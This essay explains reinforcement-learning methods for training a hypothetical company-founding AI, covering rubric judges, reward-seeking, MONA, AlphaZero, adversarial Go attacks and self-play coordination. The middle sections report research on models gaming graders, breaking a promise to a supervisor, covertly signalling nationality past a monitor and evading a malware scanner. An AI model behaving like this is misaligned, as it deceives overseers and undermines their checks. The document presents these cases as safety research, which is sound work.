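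A better judge can't fix a bad rubric. When the three leading models compared answers using the rubric, they chose the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger judge over the original model's on 85.8% of questions. When they compared overall quality without the rubric, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, and only about 9% to being correct or leaving something out.

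Rubrics for business plans are prone to the same problem, because it's easy to list what a plan should include, such as prices, competitors and a budget, but much harder to list every way it could be wrong. The evidence is limited. The models that judged overall quality could have faults of their own, Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once, and they didn't test directly whether the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline.

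Goel and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem. Their grader's scores kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps a stronger model's scores no longer kept pace, so they used the version from step 100. The plans had also become more complicated, and the grader had wrongly scored them as more efficient.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) likens exploitation to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training material. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step so that the policy can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues gave judges known biases to pinpoint when a policy starts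 to exploit them. These methods can make it harder to get undeserved credit, but they can't identify which criteria a successful company's plan would meet.

### Models that pursue the grader's approval

A policy can exploit a judge through a simple habit, such as always listing two competitors. It could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one trying to do what the developer wants, so it is difficult to detect.

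Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

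grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader rewards it) − (rate of the style when the grader rewards its opposite)

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second uses it in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents need to describe a conflict between the grader and the users. If they described only the grader's preference, a helpful model might assume that users shared it.

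The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The results changed much less from version to version when the conflict was between two of these other parties.

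The next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
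|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when they said the opposite. A developer who tested it only under the first condition would have concluded that training had made it more honest.

The researchers checked the measurement on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. These increases matched Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

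The results for o3 come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and training on the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also argues that training could favour several motives that are close to reward-seeking but carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues did test other explanations for the trend, such as later versions being better at absorbing the documents, and found that none accounted for it.

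Reward-seeking would be a particular problem in a founder model, because the model would run a company for years without anyone grading most of its decisions. If the model has learned to write careful budgets because a judge rewards them, it may stop being careful when it spends real money and no judge is checking.

### Rewarding results or approving steps

A developer who waits for real results because judges are so easy to exploit will reinforce whatever produced those results. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns rewards for making money with a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware by email. The developer adds a scanner for malicious code and penalises the agent when the scanner finds any. The agent may then learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Both steps increase the reward, although nobody would have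 approved either in advance.

The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, propose *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the discounted total of the rewards that follow. MONA maximises only the reward for the current step:

r_I(s_t, a_t) + r_A(s_t, a_t)

Here r_I is any immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the action leads to. Suppose a founder model proposes hiring a second engineer. The model is rewarded as soon as the overseer assesses the proposal, and the reward doesn't change if the company later succeeds or fails. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only by making plans that the overseer expects to work.

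This removes the incentive for multi-step cheating, in which an early action sets up a later reward. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

- **Programming:** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning rewards for correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training it learned to write very simple tests that almost any program would pass. MONA earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on thorough tests that the model had not written.
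- **Loans:** A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend based only on the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't notice. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.
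- **Blocks on a grid:** A simple agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera was supposed to end the episode when it saw the block go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one block to cover the camera and then collected the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in one block and stopped.

The approval has to be independent of results. In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The policy went back to hinting at nationality because the copy responded to the hints. Likewise, if the overseer of a founder model waited a year and approved whatever had attracted the most customers, hidden fees and misleading advertisements could earn approval again. The overseer can still learn from the histories of other companies.

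MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A founder model could still earn approval for a bad decision by describing it persuasively, so the developer has to keep each step small enough for the overseer to check properly.

MONA can also reduce performance, because the model learns only plans that its overseer can recognise as good. The researchers give the example of move 37, played by Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so MONA would have struggled to teach it. The grid experiment tested this problem more directly. When the researchers added errors to the approvals, the agent had to plan more steps ahead to do well, which made it more likely to cover the camera.

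A model can still outperform its overseer, because it's often easier to recognise a good plan than to think of one. The overseer can also consult specialists or a prediction market. In Go, a surprising move that wins is a good move, because the rules determine the winner exactly, but a surprising business strategy that makes money might be either brilliant or an undetected fraud. Farquhar and colleagues thought in early 2025 that developers could still detect and correct most cheating, and did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

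Human approval arrives immediately, so a developer using it to train a founder model avoids both the seven-year wait and the problem of dividing credit among 90,000 actions. Overseers could probably recognise many fraudulent or reckless proposals. But they would also have to choose between honest, plausible ones, and the model would learn from both their good judgement and their mistakes in those choices.

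## Why self-play works in two-player zero-sum games and fails with people

The Go programs that followed AlphaGo used self-play to become even stronger without any human games or opinions. A self-play game ends quickly with a definite winner, which removes the delay, the luck and the unreliable judges that make a founder model hard to train. But self-play works so well in Go because of particular features of the game, most of which are missing when a policy deals with customers, suppliers and employees.

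### What Go provides

The rules of Go are exact, so a program can work out the position that any move leads to and score a finished game instantly and without error. It can play as many games as the developer's computers allow. In self-play, the opponent also improves in step with the policy. A policy would learn almost nothing from opponents it always beat or always lost to. Against an equal, it wins about half the time, which is when a win-or-lose result is most informative.

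Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in this way. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. Training repeats four steps:

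1. Before each move, the program searches. It simulates many possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves it has rarely tried.
2. It converts the number of times it tried each move into a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p, because the search has looked at where the moves lead.
3. It chooses moves for both sides from π until the game ends with a result z.
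4. It adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the prediction towards the actual result. The second, a sum over the possible moves, pulls the network's probabilities towards those from the search. The third keeps θ from growing too large. The improved network then makes the next search better.

The search also helps with credit assignment. It gives AlphaZero a separate target, π, for every move, so AlphaZero can learn from a good move in a lost game. But the search needs exact rules, and there are none for how a customer will respond to a price rise, so a founder model can't look ahead in the same way.

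AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, while 5,000 specialised processors generated the self-play games. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours. Silver and colleagues then had it play 100 matches against a leading program in each type of game it had learned.

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
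| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

Earlier chess and shogi programs relied on knowledge specific to one game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a single design could be both general and strong.

### Why an equilibrium strategy is safe against anyone

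Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Let the matrix A list the first player's payoff for every combination of choices. Let x and y be the two players' strategies, meaning the probabilities with which they make each choice. The first player's average payoff is then xᵀAy. The *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that

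max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = v

The left side is the most that the first player can guarantee, even if the opponent knows x and responds perfectly. The right side is the least that the second player can hold the first player to. By the theorem, the two sides equal the same number, v, called the value of the game. If each player uses a strategy that achieves v, neither can gain by changing strategy while the other doesn't, so the pair is an *equilibrium*.

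In a fair game v is zero, and players can make chess or Go fair by taking turns to go first. A player with an equilibrium strategy then cannot lose on average. This holds for every possible y, including the strategies of grandmasters, beginners and people who play in ways that never came up in training. An opponent's mistakes can't push the payoff below v, and they often raise it, so a program can learn to beat people without ever playing against them.

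A program can find such a strategy by keeping its *regret* low. Regret is how much more a player would have scored by using the best single strategy in every round. One method, *regret matching*, chooses each action with probability proportional to its accumulated regret, ignoring negative values. Suppose a player chooses rock in the first round of rock-paper-scissors and loses to paper. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so paper would have scored 1 more than rock, and scissors 2 more. In the next round, the player chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

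In lecture slides on game-playing algorithms, Farina (2023), in *Scalability-enhancing techniques*, explains where the learners get their practice: they play against each other. It takes only a few lines to show why this works. Suppose two learners play T rounds. Let x̄ and ȳ be their average strategies, R₁ and R₂ their total regrets, and u the first player's average payoff per round. By the definition of regret,

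R₁/T = max_x xᵀAȳ − u  and  R₂/T = u − min_y x̄ᵀAy

Adding the two equations removes u:

max_x xᵀAȳ − min_y x̄ᵀAy = (R₁ + R₂)/T

The first term is at least v, because no strategy can hold the first player's best response below v. The average strategy x̄ therefore guarantees at least v − (R₁ + R₂)/T against any opponent. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the shortfall (R₁ + R₂)/T shrinks towards zero. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound for a version of regret matching that samples its actions. With high probability, the number of rounds needed to reach a shortfall of ε is at worst proportional to 1/ε², so halving the shortfall can take four times as many rounds.

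The guarantee applies to the average strategy and not necessarily to the latest one. In a naive form of self-play, each new version of a policy learns only to beat the version before it. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each version wins every game against its predecessor, so training appears to make constant progress, but the 301st version is identical to the first. The average over all versions plays each option a third of the time, which is the equilibrium.

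### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no program can learn an exact equilibrium strategy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested how far KataGo, the strongest public Go program, was from being unbeatable. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, using 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The attacker had the same moves as any other player, but it could also run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

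The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays well above the level of the best human players. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. But the attacker lost to human amateurs because it had not learned to play Go well. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

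The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, so the results form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become rare among highly skilled players.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with these rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but with further training it won 47% of games against the improved program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence after KataGo had practised for much longer. A new attacker still won 56% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They also tried two other defences.

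One defence was a nine-round arms race in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The final defender usually beat the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. The other defence was to replace the type of neural network that KataGo and similar programs use. The ring attack also worked on the new program, which was just short of superhuman according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

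Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A policy that meets only opponents that play as it does may never have to deal with a position that both misjudge. The failure is consistent with the minimax theorem, which guarantees safety against every possible opponent only for a strategy close to an equilibrium. But it shows that a policy can beat every human champion and still be far from equilibrium, even in a game with perfect rules and scoring. A founder model trained only against copies of itself could have similar weaknesses, and competitors or fraudsters would have good reason to look for them.

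### When the other side can refuse

Outside zero-sum games, even a perfect equilibrium strategy can do badly with people. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide 100 units and the other accepts or rejects it. A rejection leaves both players with nothing, so the game is not zero-sum.

Suppose self-play trains a policy in both roles of the ultimatum game, with its own payoff as the only reward. As the responder, it learns to accept an offer of 1, because 1 is more than 0. As the proposer, it learns that low offers succeed, so it offers 1 and keeps 99. This is an equilibrium, because neither role can gain more than one unit by changing its strategy alone. In one of the other equilibria, the proposer offers 40 and the responder rejects anything lower. Training could stop there if the responder rarely saw lower offers. The rewards contain no information about which equilibrium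 people use.

In laboratory experiments, people have typically rejected offers below about 20% of the total around half the time. The table uses that rate for an offer of 20. The other acceptance rates are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

| Offer | Proposer's payoff with a copy of itself | People who accept | Proposer's average payoff with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 10% | 9.9 |
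| 20 | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| 40 | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| 50 | 50 | 98% | 49 |

The policy's predicted payoff is 99, but it earns 9.9, which is 44.1 less than it would have earned by offering 40. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact acceptance rates, because an offer of 1 would earn more than an offer of 40 only if more than 54% of people accepted it.

In a zero-sum game, any payoff an opponent gives up goes to the policy. In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer of 1 unit out of 100 also deprives the proposer of the other 99. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same contrast with two small games. In the competitive game, a human mistake raises the program's payoff from an expected 3 to 7. In the cooperative game, a human mistake lowers it from an expected 8 to 1, the worst possible result.

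A responder who rejects 1 unit may not be making a mistake, since many people would rather get nothing than accept an insulting deal. Founders face similar refusals. A customer may leave over a hidden fee even when paying it would be less trouble than switching, and an engineer may resign over an unfair bonus. A policy that has bargained only with payoff-maximising copies of itself has not been trained on such refusals.

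### Two good conventions that don't mix

Self-play can fail even when both sides want exactly the same thing. Suppose a phone call drops. The two people reconnect if the original caller rings back and the other waits, or the other way round. If both ring, each finds the line busy, and if both wait, nothing happens. Either convention works equally well if both people follow the same one.

Let p be the probability that a policy follows the "original caller rings back" convention. When it plays with a copy of itself, the chance of reconnecting is

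p² + (1 − p)²

and the slope of this expression is 4p − 2. If p starts slightly above 0.5, training pushes it up to 1, and if it starts slightly below, training pushes it down to 0. Either way, the policy ends up reconnecting every time with its copy. But two developers who train policies separately have only a 50% chance of getting the same convention. If a task involves ten such conventions, two policies will agree on all of them about once in a thousand pairings, although each has a perfect record in training.

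*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) describes this as a problem of choosing between equilibria and notes that self-play doesn't solve it. More computing power doesn't help, because both policies have already reached the highest possible reward.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a partial solution. In its example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine because they are worth more, but two separately trained policies will pick the same one only a ninth of the time, for an average of 0.11 points. If both choose the odd lever out, they score 0.9 every time.

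*Other-play* finds this answer by changing what the policy maximises, to

E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

Here J is the expected reward of the two partners' policies, π₁ and π₂, and φ is a random relabelling of things that the rules treat alike, such as the nine equal levers. The relabelling makes arbitrary conventions useless, so the policy learns to rely on real differences. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, there would be no such differences, and other-play could do no better than chance.

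Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players give each other limited hints and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. Other-play relabels the colours at random. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method and paired them with one another.

| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
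|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also learning to predict which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| The same, with other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Two agents each scored about 24 with their own partners but 2.5 with each other. In one pair, one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and the other took it to mean "play your second card".

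Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Other-play did better in 15 of 20 comparisons that used the same deck, and tied in two. But its average with people was much lower than the 22.07 that similar agents scored with one another, and only slightly higher than the roughly 15.0 that people scored with a hand-written program in an earlier study. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with other agents that differed only in their random starting points, so an agent that does well with unfamiliar programs may still do poorly with people.

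*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the idea beyond relabelling by learning other transformations of play that leave the expected score roughly unchanged. Its Hanabi agents averaged 23.59 with transformed versions of their own policies, but those partners were still programs. People often agree on Hanabi conventions before they start, and *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026) says that building agents that reliably follow such conventions remains an open problem.

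### Practising with many different partners

Carroll and colleagues studied similar failures in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Both earn 20 points for each delivery. The researchers designed five small kitchens that require coordination, such as a narrow ring where two cooks going in opposite directions block each other.

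They compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a population of other agents, and agents trained with a model of human play. The human model was a crude imitation of recordings of people playing together, with about 16 games per kitchen, and it sometimes got stuck walking into its partner. The researchers then recruited 60 people online, paired each with one type of agent, and had them play all five kitchens. The agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than either other type. They did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

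The self-play agents developed rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited beside it while their human partner filled the bottom one. In the ring they would go only one way round, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. People partly compensated by learning these habits, which may be why the differences were smaller than in simulation.

However, the agents might have needed variety more than human data. In *fictitious co-play*, a developer trains several self-play agents from different starting points and saves copies from early, middle and late in training. A new agent then learns to cooperate with all these copies, skilled and unskilled, without seeing any human play.

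*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) sought partners with different conventions. In a study with 25 people, its agent did better in the ring kitchen than people paired with an expert human did on average, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.045).

Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026). Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of cooperating. Zhang and Liang's agent trained in randomly generated kitchens with six self-play partners and earlier versions of them, and it learned to predict what would happen next, including its partner's moves. When 73 people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens that it had never seen, it achieved the highest average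 score, and people rated it the most adaptable.

Varying the kitchens was not enough by itself. In a simpler task, where two agents had to meet at the same goal, self-play agents developed private conventions even when they trained with many goal locations. With new partners in new locations, they scored about half as much as the agent trained with both varied locations and varied partners.

These results show that developers can do without human data in some cooperative tasks, and they weaken the claim that self-play must fail with people. But in Overcooked the rules are known, there are six possible actions, and both players want to deliver as much soup as possible. Even a small difference in what people want can cause trouble. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup.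 An agent trained by fictitious co-play ignored this plan and added onions, which produced soups that nobody had ordered. Its training partners had all pursued the game's reward, so none had behaved like this person. For the same reason, training a proposer in the ultimatum game with a thousand varied partners would not prepare it for people who reject low offers if all those partners maximised their own payoff. The developer would have to know about such people and add partners that behave like them to the training.

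### Poker, Diplomacy and bargaining

Poker provides the best evidence that self-play can work without the minimax guarantee. *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, a talk by Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind the leading poker programs, gives results for two of them. One, Libratus, learned two-player poker entirely by self-play and beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017, winning an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets).

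The minimax theorem's guarantee covers two-player poker, which is zero-sum, but not six-player poker. Brown notes in his slides that with more players there is no known fast way to compute an equilibrium, and that an equilibrium "might not make sense to play". If each player picks a strategy from a different equilibrium, as in the dropped phone call, the combination may not be an equilibrium. Yet Pluribus, which used similar algorithms, beat professionals at six-player poker in June 2019. It played 10,000 hands, each against five of a group of 15 top players, and cost less than $150 to train. Brown concluded that the same algorithms "still work well in practice in six-player poker".

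Pluribus shows that a method can work without a proof that it will. But poker gives players few ways to cooperate. The rules forbid alliances, and what one player loses usually goes to whoever is still in the hand. Founding a company involves much more cooperation, because most sales, jobs and investments happen only if both sides expect to benefit.

The board game Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. The game is zero-sum overall, but players need each other's help because a unit often needs a neighbour's support to advance. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

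Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA from scratch, without human games, on two versions of no-press Diplomacy. In the two-player version, DORA became superhuman. In the seven-player version, an agent trained on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA playing with six human-trained agents did worse than they did. The copies of DORA had apparently settled on an equilibrium incompatible with the way people play. The map and basic rules were the same in both versions, so the comparison is good evidence that the number of players made the difference. However, the seven-player tests used agents that imitated people rather than real people.

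The following year, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found a way to keep self-play close to human habits. They first trained a policy τ to imitate human games. Each player in self-play then maximised

u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

where u is the expected payoff, D measures how far the policy π has moved from τ, and λ sets the price of moving. For a single decision with known payoffs Q, the best policy chooses each action in proportion to τ × exp(Q/λ). Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 1, the policy chooses B 11% of the time. With λ at 0.1 it chooses B 23% of the time, and with λ at 0.01 almost always. The policy can therefore ignore human habits when there is a lot to gain, and follow them when the alternatives are about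 equally good, as they are with arbitrary conventions.

The researchers tested two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. Simply starting self-play from a policy that imitated people did not work as well, because the policy still drifted away from human play during training. Later in 2022, Meta's Cicero combined similar planning with a language model trained on messages from human games. It negotiated in English in the full version of Diplomacy and scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league.

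Language is a huge collection of conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues note that agents that learned a cooperative game from scratch, with free communication, would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Even agents that start with English can lose it. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis and colleagues, 2017), two agents negotiated how to divide a set of objects that each valued differently. They first learned to imitate human negotiations from a collection of 5,805 dialogues (*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, 2019). Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for the value of the objects they won, which made them much better negotiators.

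But when both agents kept learning, their language drifted away from English. The reward depended only on the deal, so they could change what their words meant without losing reward, as long as they changed together. Lewis and colleagues prevented this by training only one agent, against a fixed model that imitated human negotiators. The learner had to keep using language the model could respond to, but it could learn nothing about how people react to a hard bargain beyond what the recorded negotiations contained.

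## Self-play in language models and what self-made tasks can teach

Self-play can supply tasks as well as opponents. One copy of a language model writes problems and another solves them, so the developer doesn't need human examples. This would be especially useful for training a model to found companies, where good examples are scarce.

### How the loop works

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained models on small Python programs, starting from a single program that simply returned its input. Each cycle has four steps:

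1. The model acts as the *proposer* and writes a program and an input for it.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program twice. If the program crashes or gives two different outputs, the system discards it. Otherwise the output becomes the correct answer.
3. The same model acts as the *solver*. It sees the program and the input, and tries several times to predict the output.
4. The interpreter checks the predictions, and the algorithm updates the model in both roles.

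In two variants, the solver works backwards from the output to an input, or writes a program that fits some examples.

If p is the solver's success rate, the proposer earns 0 when p is 0 or 1, because the solver then learns nothing, and 1 − p otherwise. This pays most for problems that the solver hardly ever gets right. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, used a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time:

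exp(−[p(1 − p) − 0.25]² / 0.02)

| Successes in 8 attempts | Proposer's reward, *Absolute Zero* | Proposer's reward, *SPICE* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.04 |

When Liu, Jin and colleagues tried both formulas in their own system, the average test score was 40.7% with the first and 44.9% with the second.

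### A curriculum more than a contest

In Go, the players have opposite goals, and self-play is used to approach an equilibrium between them. In the proposer–solver loop, the developer mainly wants a better solver, so the proposer's job is to find useful exercises. If the two roles had exactly opposite rewards, the proposer would do best by writing impossible problems.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tried such a zero-sum version with general instructions instead of programs. A separate model scored the answers, and the proposer earned the negative of the solver's average score. In some experiments the exchanges degenerated into nonsense. They then gave both roles an extra reward for clear instructions and helpful answers, as rated by the original model. The game was no longer zero-sum, and training could continue more or less indefinitely.

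The loop produces a curriculum. When Liu, Jin and colleagues gave later proposers' questions to a solver saved early in training, the solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they gave an early proposer's questions to later solvers, the success rate rose from 55% to 85%. These figures show only that each role improved relative to the other. Finding out whether the solver became better at anything else requires outside tests.

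### What the models gained

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained a model by having it play zero-sum games against a copy of itself. The games were noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game. They then tested the model on mathematics and general reasoning. The table shows average scores from three of the projects, each of which used its own set of tests.

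| Training | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-made Python problems (Zhao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2% | 50.4% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 19.2% |
| Three games (Liu, Yu and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| Questions written from documents (Liu, Jin and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8% | 44.9% |

The gain is surprising because the games contained no mathematics problems. Training on poker alone raised the Qwen model's score to 43.4%, while training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it only to 39.7%. The researchers found that habits such as working through cases one by one appeared in both the games and the mathematics solutions. They didn't test whether the negotiation game made the model better at negotiating with people.

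Kuba and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o preferred a trained model's answers to those of the original, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The rate was 40.6% after self-play and 40.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions. Both were improvements despite being below 50%, because ties were possible. Adding self-play after the ordinary training raised the rate to 43.1%, but performance on one set of typical chatbot questions got worse.

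The Qwen models gained about ten points and the Llama models two or three, which suggests that self-play depends heavily on what a model has already learned. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Given many attempts at each problem, models trained with the *Absolute Zero* method stayed within the limits of their original models. Training made them succeed more often but did not clearly extend what they could do.

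Some evidence points the other way. In *Beyond Pass@1* (2025), self-play raised the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts by 18.3 and 22.8 percentage points on two mathematics competitions. But these gains were measured against ordinary reinforcement learning, not the untrained model, and the self-made problems were variations on problems from an existing collection.

### Where outside information enters

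A proposer can write a program without knowing what it will output. Running the program in an interpreter then reveals a fact that the model may have lacked, and this can be repeated millions of times. Other checkers can also provide such facts. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses software that solves optimisation problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to verify proofs of self-made theorems. After 200 rounds, its 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each problem.

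Without a checker, a developer can reward the solver for giving its own most common answer. Suppose 60% of the model's answers are that cafés prefer a monthly repair contract, and 40% are that they prefer to pay per visit. The reward pushes the 60% towards 100%, even though no evidence from cafés has been added. This helps if the model's most common answer is usually right, and makes things worse if it is usually wrong.

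Such labels can become less accurate as training continues. Liu, Jin and colleagues report that in R-Zero, an earlier method that treats the solver's majority answer as correct, the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 63%. In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority answers had fallen to 35% by the last of five rounds. The problems were also getting harder, so this doesn't prove that earlier errors were causing later ones.

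In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the interpreter more carefully. They trained a small model to predict the outputs of self-made Python programs, with and without a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. They also varied whether the rewards used the interpreter's answers or the model's own.

| Solver's reward | With the filter | Without the filter |
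|---|---|---|
| Matching the interpreter's answer | 71% | below 1% |
| Agreeing with its own other attempts | 67% | below 1% |

The untrained model scored about 14%. Without the filter, rewarding agreement taught the solver to give consistent answers whether or not they were right. Rewarding correct answers failed too, because the training problems filled up with programs whose output changed from run to run. In a simpler programming language where output could not change between runs, rewarding correct answers left the model near its starting level, while rewarding agreement still made it worse.

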